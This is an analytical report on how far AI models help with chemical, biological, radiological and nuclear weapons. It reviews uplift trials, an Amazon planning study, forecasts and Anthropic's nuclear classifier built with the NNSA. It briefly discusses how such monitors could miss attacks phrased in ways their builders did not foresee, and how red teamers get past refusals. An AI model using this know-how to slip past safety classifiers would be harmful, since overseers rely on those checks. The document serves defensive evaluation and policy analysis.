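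The tests of Mythos 5.1 rely more on expert judgement. Specialists worked with a version of the model that had most of its safeguards removed, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (insight that only a few world-leading experts could offer). The median rating in biology was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4. Experts who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model no higher. The ratings record what experts think they gained, and the system card reports no internet-only group for comparison.

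In another exercise, Anthropic asked five PhD-level biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using AI, to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease in 16 hours. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

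Seven of nine participants said that the task would have been impossible without the model. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how they would have done without it. It does suggest that AI can provide some of the knowledge of another specialty to biologists who already know how to work in a laboratory.

Trained users also cope better with the model's mistakes. Reviewers found figures wrong by a factor of ten or more, quantities that turned out to be guesses, and early plans that were too optimistic. The model readily corrected its errors when a user objected, but people who didn't know enough to object carried them forward. It also produced few new ideas and repeatedly proposed the same design. Anthropic therefore treats Mythos 5.1 as possibly able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but not as a replacement for the rare experts needed to develop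 new ones.

Anthropic has stated the risk more bluntly for Claude Fable 5, a related model for general use, writing that the model "could provide significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. That judgement applies to the model without safeguards, and Anthropic blocks much of this help for ordinary users.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a laboratory trial with trained biologists. In a February 2026 commentary, METR called for pilot studies of how AI helps experts. It warned that teams of experts are harder to recruit than students, and that success is harder to define when the work is new.

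### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement about biological risk is about how far the need for practical skill protects against misuse. Bajema and Zarka think it remains a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on this barrier create a false sense of security.

Brent and McKelvey begin with a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a working bomb, though he was not a trained chemist. They argue that his case shows a determined person can do difficult technical work without an apprenticeship. But a single success can't show how often people fail, because those who give up rarely become case studies. Living cells are also less predictable than chemicals, so the example may not carry over to biology.

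The Active Site trial gives a better idea of the failure rate. More than 90 per cent of the beginners in the internet-only group did not complete the three central tasks in eight weeks, even with a laboratory and materials provided. However, more than half taught themselves to grow cells to the required standard, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. This result supports Brent and McKelvey.

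Brent and McKelvey argue that what makes such projects succeed can be put into words, and that a language model can therefore supply it. Defenders of tacit knowledge disagree, arguing that some skill lies in the hands and eyes. The participants' fondness for YouTube complicates both positions. It suggests that watching someone do the work helped more than reading about it, so text alone may not be enough. But anyone can watch a video for free, so this part of the skill isn't confined to laboratories.

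Brent and McKelvey asked three models from 2024 about recovering a virus, as a test case, and report that the instructions were correct. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

The laboratory evidence contradicts them most clearly here. Brent is a molecular biologist who knows what to ask and can recognise a good answer. The novices in the Active Site trial had newer models, but they often received wrong sequences and materials, and many could not tell that these were wrong.

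The same finding also weakens the argument that beginners fail because they lack tacit knowledge. A wrong DNA sequence is an error in written information, and even a beginner with perfect lab technique would have failed because of it. Some of the failures that look like evidence for tacit knowledge were therefore failures of the models, which better models can correct. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology already make fewer errors of this kind.

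On balance, a lack of hands-on skill still seriously hindered beginners using the models of mid-2025, and Brent and McKelvey's conclusion about the models of 2024 was too strong. Their warning against relying on this obstacle is much more persuasive, because it has never stopped people who already have the skill, and nobody knows how much it will hinder beginners as the models improve.

### What forecasters expected

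Before the Active Site results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a success rate of 12 per cent with the internet alone and 27 per cent with AI. The actual rates were 6.6 per cent and 5.2 per cent, respectively.

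The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was at first. The superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8 and 16 per cent, though they too expected AI to double the success rate. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from the differences between them.

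The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, defined as killing at least 100,000 people or doing $1 trillion of damage. The definition includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and AI need not be involved. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, but the forecasters disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a two-hundredfold range.

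Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results and one another's predictions. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Although the result had surprised most of them, the small change is reasonable because one trial of beginners provides little evidence about accidents, states or trained scientists.

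Parry and colleagues also found that the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 per cent if, in a repeat of the trial, 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. But the forecasters' median prediction for the AI group's success rate was only 7 per cent in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat. They made these predictions before Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its successors.

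## A four-domain planning study by Amazon

Unlike the biology trials, a study Amazon published in July 2026 covered all four CBRN classes under one design, which allows a comparison of how much AI helps with each. Working with Nemesys Insights, an outside assessor, the company's researchers had 527 people write plans for imaginary attacks, some with help from an unreleased AI model, and asked 67 experts to judge the plans. The model often gave expert-level help, but it provided what Amazon calls material uplift only for radiological weapons.

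### Writing a plan and revising one

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, largely through universities and social media, and over 2,000 signed up. After checking applicants' education, the researchers assigned 120 to 139 people to each class of weapon and split them into three roughly equal groups.

The control group had six hours to write a plan using the internet, and the model-only group had six hours to write one using the AI model. The crossover group wrote a plan with the internet on the first day and had four hours on a second day to revise it with the model. People who had the model averaged about 19 conversations each with it.

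The researchers used this design to measure two kinds of help. Generative uplift is help in writing a plan, which they measured by comparing the model-only group's plans with all the plans that people wrote using the internet. Revisionist uplift is help in revising a plan, which they measured by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with the same people's first-day plans.

A chatbot's effects on writing and revising can differ. For example, it might help a student get started but spoil a good draft by replacing the student's best paragraphs with generic ones. In at least one of the study's four domains, both effects were statistically significant but ran in opposite directions, so measuring only one would have given a misleading picture.

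The figures for revising plans are less reliable than those for writing them, because nobody revised a plan without the model. People usually improve their work when they return to it for four more hours, so some of the crossover group's gains may have come from the extra time. The comparison for writing doesn't have this problem, since everyone had six hours.

At least two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan independently. The technical experts knew the relevant science, while the operational experts knew how terrorists and criminals work and how the authorities catch them. The researchers brought in another expert when scores differed widely. None of the experts knew which plans people had written with AI, and staff removed obvious clues, such as a remark about what the chatbot had said. Some experts may still have recognised a chatbot's style.

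### The rule for material uplift

The material uplift threshold comes from Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which requires more than uplift alone. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model crosses the threshold if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction that provides material uplift and lets a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". The 2026 study tested each part of this definition separately.

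The central test was for material uplift, which required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10 per cent of the scale in at least one of the experts' scores. The improvement had to meet both conditions for writing and again for revising.

Amazon's researchers adjusted their significance test for multiple comparisons with the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Without a correction, a researcher who makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive, even if the model has no effect.

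Suppose that experts score plans from 0 to 10 and a study makes 20 comparisons. On one score, the internet group averages 4.0 and the model group 4.6, with a p-value of 0.001. Correcting for the 20 comparisons raises the p-value to 0.02, so the difference is significant, but 0.6 points is only 6 per cent of the scale, which is too small to count as material uplift. On another score, the model group averages 1.5 points more, or 15 per cent of the scale, but the plans vary so much that the p-value is 0.01. The corrected value is 0.2, so the difference isn't significant and doesn't count as material uplift either.

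The rule produces few false alarms, but it can miss real effects. If scores in the invented study typically varied by about two points, and 45 people had the model and 90 did not, the rule would detect a true gain of one point only about four times in ten. Requiring uplift in both writing and revising makes a miss even more likely. A model could help novices write decent plans instead of hopeless ones and still not count as providing material uplift, because it did little to improve existing plans. An attacker needs only one of the two kinds of help, so a stricter safety rule would count either as material uplift.

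### Expert-level help and material uplift

The experts rated the model's scientific instruction on a four-step scale and judged it equal to an expert's or better in 69 per cent of cases for chemical weapons, 68 per cent for radiological, 26 per cent for nuclear and 19 per cent for biological. The model exceeded Amazon's 10 per cent threshold for this test in every domain, but it also met the rule for material uplift only in the radiological domain.

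Chemistry had the highest share of expert-level ratings, but the study detected no scientific uplift there. The simplest explanation is that people could find equally useful material on the internet. Chemical plans improved operationally when people revised them with the model, and the gain came close to the threshold, but the extra day may have inflated it.

The biological result is harder to reconcile with earlier work, since Anthropic's 2025 trial found that AI help greatly improved written plans. Anthropic used a different model and marking scheme and gave people more time, and any of these could explain the difference. Amazon's result shows only that its model gave novices no detectable material help with one biological scenario in a few hours.

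Two further tests are less informative than they appear. One was meant to detect whether the model gave interactive scientific instruction. An answer passed if it contained both an instructional word, such as "steps", and a scientific one, such as "gram", a standard that a bread recipe would meet. Between 96 and 98 per cent of the plans passed in each domain, so the test couldn't distinguish one domain from another.

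For the other test, of reliability, the researchers compared the experts' estimates of success with the record of real plots. In a database of attacks by non-state groups, 214 of 387 chemical plots led to the use of a chemical, but only three of 42 radiological plots led to the use of radioactive material. The researchers therefore required an average 55 per cent chance of delivery for chemical plans and only 7 per cent for radiological ones. The radiological plans passed with an average estimate of 23 per cent.

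Using the historical record as the threshold makes some sense, because a plan that improves on a poor record may be a real change. However, the experts also gave the radiological plans about a one in five chance of causing mass casualties, which the researchers defined as at least 100, while none of the 42 real plots did so. The experts judged the plans on paper, where an attacker doesn't lose their nerve or get arrested, so their estimates are not forecasts of real attacks.

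The radiological plans passed all of Amazon's tests, but the researchers still describe the model as below the threshold overall. This is hard to reconcile with the wording of the policy, since a radiological weapon is a CBRN weapon. The researchers describe the radiological result as only slightly above the line, which may be why they treated it as a reason for more safeguards instead of a breach.

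### Radiological weapons

The two main types of radiological weapon are the radiological dispersal device, or "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material, and the radiological exposure device, which irradiates people who come near it. The US National Academies' *Managing the Risks and Benefits of Radioactive Sources* (2024) warns that radioactive sources in commonly used tools and equipment could be used to make either. It recommends finding alternatives to these materials, making more people aware of the risk and strengthening security. Both weapons are simpler in design than a nuclear weapon, and the National Academies call them "persistent concerns".

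They are also much less destructive. Specialists generally expect a dirty bomb to do most of its damage through fear, disruption and cleanup costs. A 1987 accident with a medical radiation source in Goiânia, Brazil, killed four people, but the authorities checked about 112,000 for contamination.

The study can't show why the model helped most in the radiological domain. One possibility is that few novices know much about radiation, so a clear explanation improves their plans more than it would in a subject they already partly understand. A radiological plan may also depend less on delicate laboratory work, which is hard to describe convincingly on paper.

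Amazon's researchers told the experts to judge each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, and better scores at a single stage were enough to meet the rule. This is a sensible way to find out where a model helps, but a plan could do well on the later stages without any realistic way of getting strongly radioactive material, which is the main obstacle. The result therefore does not mean that the model removed that obstacle.

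### Amazon's response

Amazon trained the model on additional examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated the system that filters its answers. When the researchers retested the model under the same framework, it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The company looked for a problem, found one in an unexpected place and fixed it before release, which is how pre-release testing should work. But a retest with ordinary participants mainly shows that the model no longer helps people who ask in ordinary ways. Testing safeguards properly also requires people skilled at getting past refusals, like one of the teams in RAND's exercise.

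Amazon had already reported a similar result in January 2026, in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). That paper describes a Nemesys study with nearly 800 participants, which also found meaningful uplift only in the radiological domain and led to extra safeguards. The July study does not name its model, and neither account says whether they describe the same exercise, so the two results shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

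The Nova 2.0 Lite evaluation also shows what a company can miss by relying on automated tests. Krishna and colleagues ran six sets of automated tests for CBRN risks, all on biology or chemistry, so only the study with human participants could have revealed the radiological problem. Nova 2.0 Lite was not especially strong in biology, scoring 0.29 on the Virology Capabilities Test, half of what Claude Mythos 5.1 later scored on an updated version. Stronger models may well give more radiological help than Amazon's did, unless their safeguards prevent it.

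Amazon's methods had improved a great deal in a year. For Nova Premier in 2025, Nemesys had three experts score the model's answers to 120 biology prompts, without a comparison group. The model answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. The answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold, and Amazon judged it safe to release.

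### Plans on paper

Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were predicting what would happen if someone tried. In the Active Site trial, experienced virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed in a laboratory, and Amazon's experts may have made the same mistake. If they were equally optimistic about plans from every group, the comparison between groups could still be sound. It would be less sound if they overestimated fluent, well-organised plans more than others, because language models improve fluency more reliably than anything else.

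The nuclear scenario covered obtaining and smuggling nuclear material, but not building or using a weapon. The finding of "no material uplift" in the nuclear domain therefore does not show whether the model could help with weapon design.

The choice is defensible because the science of nuclear weapons is largely secret, and a company can't check a model's answers against information it isn't allowed to see. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), which draws on meetings with nuclear security experts, recommends avoiding this problem by focusing on the security of nuclear facilities and materials. The experts considered the theft of material that could be used in a weapon to be among the most severe outcomes. Testing whether a model can help with weapon design requires a government partner, such as the US nuclear security agency that worked with Anthropic on a nuclear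 classifier.

Amazon also had an interest in the outcome, since it was testing its own model and would decide whether to release it. This is less worrying because the researchers fixed their criteria in advance, an outside firm took part, the scoring was blind, and Amazon published a result that was inconvenient for it. But outsiders can't repeat the test, because the model is unnamed and unreleased.

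The thresholds were also partly a matter of judgement. The researchers chose the 10 per cent bar for expert-level ratings and the 70 per cent bar for interactive instruction after talking to experts. Requiring a gain of 10 per cent of the scale is also a convention, since a rise of one point in an expert's score rather than 0.9 makes no difference to a real attack. Radiological planning might have missed a slightly higher bar, and chemical planning might have met a slightly lower one, or passed under a rule that counted writing and revising separately. The broad pattern, in which radiological plans gained most and biological plans least, is more informative than which domains met the bar.

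### How other developers rate the radiological risk

Google has reported less worrying results. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), an outside group found that the model's radiological and nuclear answers were accurate but not detailed enough to act on. The group did not measure uplift. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares the next model's help with what experts could find on the web, and finds minimal uplift in all four domains. In the radiological domain, the model mostly saved time. Outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels.

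Google's and Amazon's findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two companies measured different things. Google had experts judge whether the model offered anything beyond the web, while Amazon measured what novices managed to do in six hours. An expert may see nothing new in an answer that a student would never have found or understood in that time. Amazon's approach is therefore more relevant to the risk from novices. The models also differed, which could explain some of the gap between the findings.

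OpenAI gives nuclear and radiological weapons lower priority. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved them out of the categories that the company tests most closely and into a group that needs more research. The company put nuclear research first because it expected nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still described the company's safeguards as mainly for biological and chemical threats, with work on radiological and nuclear scenarios continuing. Anthropic likewise wrote the weapons thresholds in its scaling policy for chemical and biological weapons, although the framework it publishes to comply with California law also covers radiological and nuclear threats.

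Much of this ranking depends on how much harm a company counts as severe. OpenAI's 2025 policy sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which a dirty bomb would be unlikely to reach. Its later framework, written to meet legal requirements, sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Contamination in the centre of a large city could plausibly do $1 billion in damage even if hardly anyone died. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a separate level for help with CBRN attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". A radiological attack would fit better there than alongside a pandemic, but Google DeepMind doesn't rate radiological weapons separately in the framework.

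## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency

Amazon's nuclear scenario did not include weapon design. Anthropic went further with help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff began testing Claude in April 2024, and by August 2025 the two organisations had built a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. It did well in a small test on invented conversations, but outsiders know much less about how it performs on real ones. Many experts also doubt that a chatbot could give much help to someone who has no material for a bomb.

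### Why a company cannot test alone

Anyone grading a model's answer has to know the correct one. This is manageable in biology, because scientists publish most of the relevant work and companies can hire virologists. Bajema and Zarka point out that in the nuclear field, the basic principles are widely available but critical design details remain highly classified. The people who know those details can't discuss them with a company's staff.

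A tester without a security clearance can't tell whether a model has worked out something secret or made up something plausible. Asking a government expert doesn't fully solve the problem, because confirming that an answer is right reveals the secret.

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never seen a government document. *AI "Born Secret"?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A company that pushed its model to produce a design might likewise create secret information just by running the test.

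Much information about the civilian nuclear industry is also secret, including how operators guard their sites. The experts who advised the Frontier Model Forum said that without such details, AI companies struggle to work out how an attack might happen, design a realistic test or decide what result should worry them.

### From red teaming to a classifier

According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA's red teaming started with Claude 3 Sonnet. It took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published the results, so outsiders don't know how much the model could tell an expert.

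After a year of testing, the work moved on to safeguards. The NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic reports that the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the contents with the company. This avoided much of the secrecy problem, because a company can learn to recognise suspicious questions without learning the answers.

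Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, which the company compares to an email spam filter. They needed conversations to test it on, but the NNSA couldn't release classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so the company used example prompts from the agency to generate new ones, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and the company made changes and repeated the process.

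When Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, it was already running on a portion of Claude's traffic. The company called it an experimental addition to its safeguards.

The partnerships that Hersman and Nelson want for chemical weapons would require more information sharing than the nuclear classifier did. The NNSA's list shows that a government can give a company useful information while keeping most of its secrets.

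### How much the test figures prove

The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2 per cent and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of prompts correctly. An early version of Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) wrongly described the 5.2 per cent as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, an error Axios later corrected.

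Anthropic published percentages without the underlying counts, but the mix of prompts can be estimated. The classifier missed 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts, and these misses were its only errors. Since its overall error rate was 3.8 per cent, harmful prompts made up about 73 per cent of the test set (3.8 divided by 5.2). A set of 300 prompts would therefore contain about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

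Anthropic wrote that the absence of false positives suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. Eighty harmless prompts are too few to support this. If the classifier wrongly flags a proportion p of harmless conversations, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

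(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 80 harmless prompts, the true rate could be as high as 3/80, or nearly 4 per cent. Even if all 300 prompts had been harmless, it could still be as high as 1 per cent.

Such rates matter when a service has many users. As a hypothetical example, suppose students, engineers and others have 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects with a chatbot each month, and there are also ten harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 3.75 per cent, the classifier would flag 3,750 harmless conversations and nine or ten harmful ones, so about one flag in 400 would be correct. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, it would flag 100 harmless conversations, and about one flag in 12 would be correct. The real rate may well be that low, but showing this would take about 3,000 tests on harmless conversations without a false positive.

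The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real conversations, but Anthropic found that real ones were less clear-cut. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic identified these mistakes by using a second system to summarise several flagged conversations together, which provided more context. The false positive rate in real use is therefore above zero, but the company hasn't published it.

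A false-positive rate that is tolerable for monitoring conversations may be too high for blocking answers. Anthropic describes the classifier as a monitoring tool, so a student whose conversation it wrongly flags may never notice, though the conversation gets a further review that the student didn't expect. If a company used the same classifier to block answers, as Anthropic does with its biology classifiers, the student wouldn't get an answer.

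The detection rate is also uncertain. The test used about 220 harmful prompts, so the true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 91 to 97 per cent. A weapons project would involve many questions, which gives the classifier more than one chance to catch it. But its misses probably aren't independent, because a way of asking that works once is likely to work again. Two harmful questions in a row would therefore probably get past it more often than the roughly 0.3 per cent of the time expected if misses were independent.

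The test is also somewhat circular. Anthropic built the classifier from the NNSA's indicators and generated the test prompts from the NNSA's examples, so a high score mainly shows that the classifier learned what the agency was looking for. An attacker trying to avoid attention might ask in ways the agency hadn't thought of.

Anthropic reports one encouraging example from real use. Some of its red teamers sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier flagged them. This is a fairer test than the invented prompts because the red teamers didn't write theirs with the classifier in mind. However, Anthropic did not report how many such prompts the classifier missed, and its staff are not real attackers.

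### Khlaaf's objections

Gault (2025), in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, reported criticisms of the project by Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety. Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies. The institute summarises her view of Anthropic's promise as "both a magic trick and security theater".

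Khlaaf's main argument is that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the NNSA's testers could hardly have caught it revealing any. A reassuring result would then be little evidence that their questions were thorough, and a classifier meant to stop the model from revealing such secrets would be pointless.

She is largely right about the red teaming. If a model contains nothing dangerous, a red team that finds nothing hasn't shown that it is good at finding dangerous material. Since the results are secret, outsiders can't tell whether there was anything to find.

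The argument is less convincing against the classifier. The NNSA's staff know a great deal about weapons development from their own work, so their indicators need not be limited to subjects on which Claude 3 Sonnet gave good answers. The classifier can also help show what a user is trying to do, and someone who keeps asking for help with a nuclear weapon deserves attention even if every answer is useless.

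Khlaaf's argument also assumes that models cannot go far beyond their training data. That was reasonable for the models of 2024, but current ones can solve scientific problems that have no published solution. Phillips's paper suggests that public sources were already enough for a design on paper, though nobody built it to see whether it would work. Some secret knowledge comes from decades of experiments and would be hard to work out by reasoning alone. Anthropic presents the classifier as preparation for more capable models, which is a better defence than anything known about the model the NNSA first tested.

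Khlaaf also objects that such partnerships give private companies access to very sensitive data. Anthropic's access seems to have been narrow in this project, because the NNSA chose what to put on the list and withheld the rest. But the list could help someone avoid detection if it leaked, so Anthropic has to protect it.

The objection applies more strongly to the government's wider plans for AI. ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, reports that the NNSA asked companies for ideas on using AI in its core work, including developing nuclear weapons. The request, which closed in January 2026, covered classified AI systems and preparing data to train them. According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, Congress has also given the Energy Department $150 million to work with industry on AI models, and the national laboratories hold decades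 of archived scientific data that could help train these models.

A model trained on classified weapons data would presumably stay on secure government systems, but someone could steal it or leak what it contains. Bajema and Zarka warn that secret designs become more exposed to cyberattack as governments digitise them. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, see related proliferation risks in using generative AI to license civilian nuclear power facilities. If companies gained access to nuclear secrets, Khlaaf's first objection would weaken, because a classifier would have something to protect, but her second would become more serious.

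### How much AI could matter for nuclear weapons

Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help established nuclear weapons programmes work faster without bringing the weapons within reach of many new actors, which they sum up as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". They conclude that AI doesn't significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a nuclear programme because it can't supply the material for a weapon.

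Between 20 and 42 experts answered each nuclear question. Most agreed that specialised models with good data could help with design and simulation. They expected less from generative AI, the type behind chatbots, especially for specialised or classified designs. They were also sceptical that robotics and 3D printing would help much with the most sensitive parts.

A terrorist group without nuclear material would therefore gain almost nothing from a perfect design. The design would matter if the group stole enough material, so keeping design knowledge secret is mostly a backup in case efforts to secure the material fail. The classifier strengthens that backup with little apparent downside, which seems worthwhile given how many people a nuclear explosion could kill.

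The Frontier Model Forum's experts put more emphasis on the first line. They were most worried about theft of material and about sabotage that releases radiation from a nuclear facility, which doesn't require a bomb. They thought AI might help attackers piece together scattered public information, plan an attack or deceive staff. Nuclear operators have traditionally been open with the public about safety, which was less risky when people had to request documents and read them one at a time.

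A classifier for weapons development might miss this kind of help, because the questions could look like ordinary ones about buildings or computer networks. The Forum says it is hard to separate dangerous knowledge specific to nuclear security from knowledge that would help someone attack any critical infrastructure. It suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may do more good than concentrating on AI models. These sites already use several independent barriers, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

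Among states, Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help newcomers to nuclear weapons more than established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs. A new programme may have reactors, engineers and years of government funding, so a lack of nuclear material is less of an absolute barrier. Bajema and Zarka warn that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could shorten such a programme and make it harder to detect, leaving other governments less time to respond.

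But a government with a nuclear programme has little reason to ask Claude for help when it can run a model on its own computers. Bajema and Zarka therefore recommend strengthening inspections and export controls and using AI to find violations. According to *AI*, a Department of Energy page about its national security work, AI is already improving the early detection of possible nuclear proliferation.

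Many nuclear specialists worry more about AI inside existing arsenals than about AI helping someone acquire a weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 people, which was mostly about command systems. The participants thought that AI that advises leaders on nuclear decisions could pose extreme risks, and that AI in weapons research might be less risky. The meeting provides limited evidence about proliferation, which was not its main subject.

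Participants at the meeting usefully compared AI with nuclear material. Both have civilian and military uses, but the participants thought a wider variety of people could misuse AI, even with safeguards in place. Governments can count and guard nuclear material because it is scarce and physical. They can't control software in the same way, which is a good reason to keep controls on the material as the main defence.

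Bajema and Zarka add that nuclear experts could become complacent, because their own field changes slowly while AI changes quickly.

### Other developers and government testing in 2026

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Little public evidence shows that any have. Five months after the announcement, the Forum's nuclear update mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard but did not name any other company that had adopted this one. OpenAI's later safety framework described its work on nuclear scenarios as still in progress. A company could be using the classifier without saying so, but outsiders have no way to check.

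A political dispute then put the partnership in doubt. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude because it wanted assurances about mass surveillance and weapons that act without human involvement. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. An NNSA spokesperson did not say what this meant for the classifier.

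Anthropic can run the existing classifier without the government, but it would need the NNSA's help to keep the indicators up to date. Because the partnership is voluntary, an unrelated dispute between Anthropic and the government could weaken the safeguard.

Some government testing of Anthropic's models continued. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, has separate testing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026, a spokesperson described them as "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That month, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

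By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is essential for questions about weapon design. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations covered nuclear risks.

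The Energy Department says it leads the government's nuclear and radiological testing of advanced models through the NNSA. In October 2024 a presidential memorandum gave the department 120 days to seek a way to test models quickly for these risks, using secret information where necessary. A month later the government set up a taskforce to coordinate such work. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members included the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

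The United States therefore has people who can judge a model's nuclear answers and agreements that give the government access to models from at least five developers. Officials can find out whether other companies' models are dangerous even if those companies don't adopt Anthropic's classifier. However, Rozen (2026) reported in August, in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, that the newest federal tests measure hacking ability.

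In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists recommends that agencies be able to check claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances. The US government is well placed to do this for nuclear weapons because it has secret knowledge that companies lack. The public still has to trust both the government and the companies. Officials can't publish the test questions or answers, but they could probably say, without helping anyone build a weapon, which models they had tested for nuclear risks and whether any had needed changes before release.

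## Satellites and missiles: AI in space-related attacks

Building a nuclear bomb requires nuclear material, however good the design, but no similar requirement protects satellites. They are already in orbit, and the computers that control them are on the ground, often linked to the kind of ordinary company networks that AI systems have become good at breaking into. Hackers working for Russia and China have used chatbots to read about satellite communications, and a group in Yemen used one to write software for missiles. But as of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed an AI-enabled attack on a satellite or the systems that control it.

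### Why satellites are exposed

The Secure World Foundation sorts counterspace weapons into five types: satellites that approach other satellites, missiles fired from the ground, interference with signals, directed energy such as lasers, and cyberattacks. In CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), the foundation's Victoria Samson said its latest survey covers 13 countries. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have carried out destructive anti-satellite tests. A chatbot that explains documents and writes code is most useful for cyberattacks, which smaller groups can also carry out.

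Satellites are hard to defend partly because they stay in use for so long. Many older ones have no cyber protection at all, according to an expert quoted by Pultarova in *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*. The Space Review's *To guard against cyberattacks in space, researchers ask "what if?"* adds that operators can't easily upgrade the hardware after launch. They can often send new software by radio, but they could lose the satellite if an update is faulty, so they have to test it carefully first.

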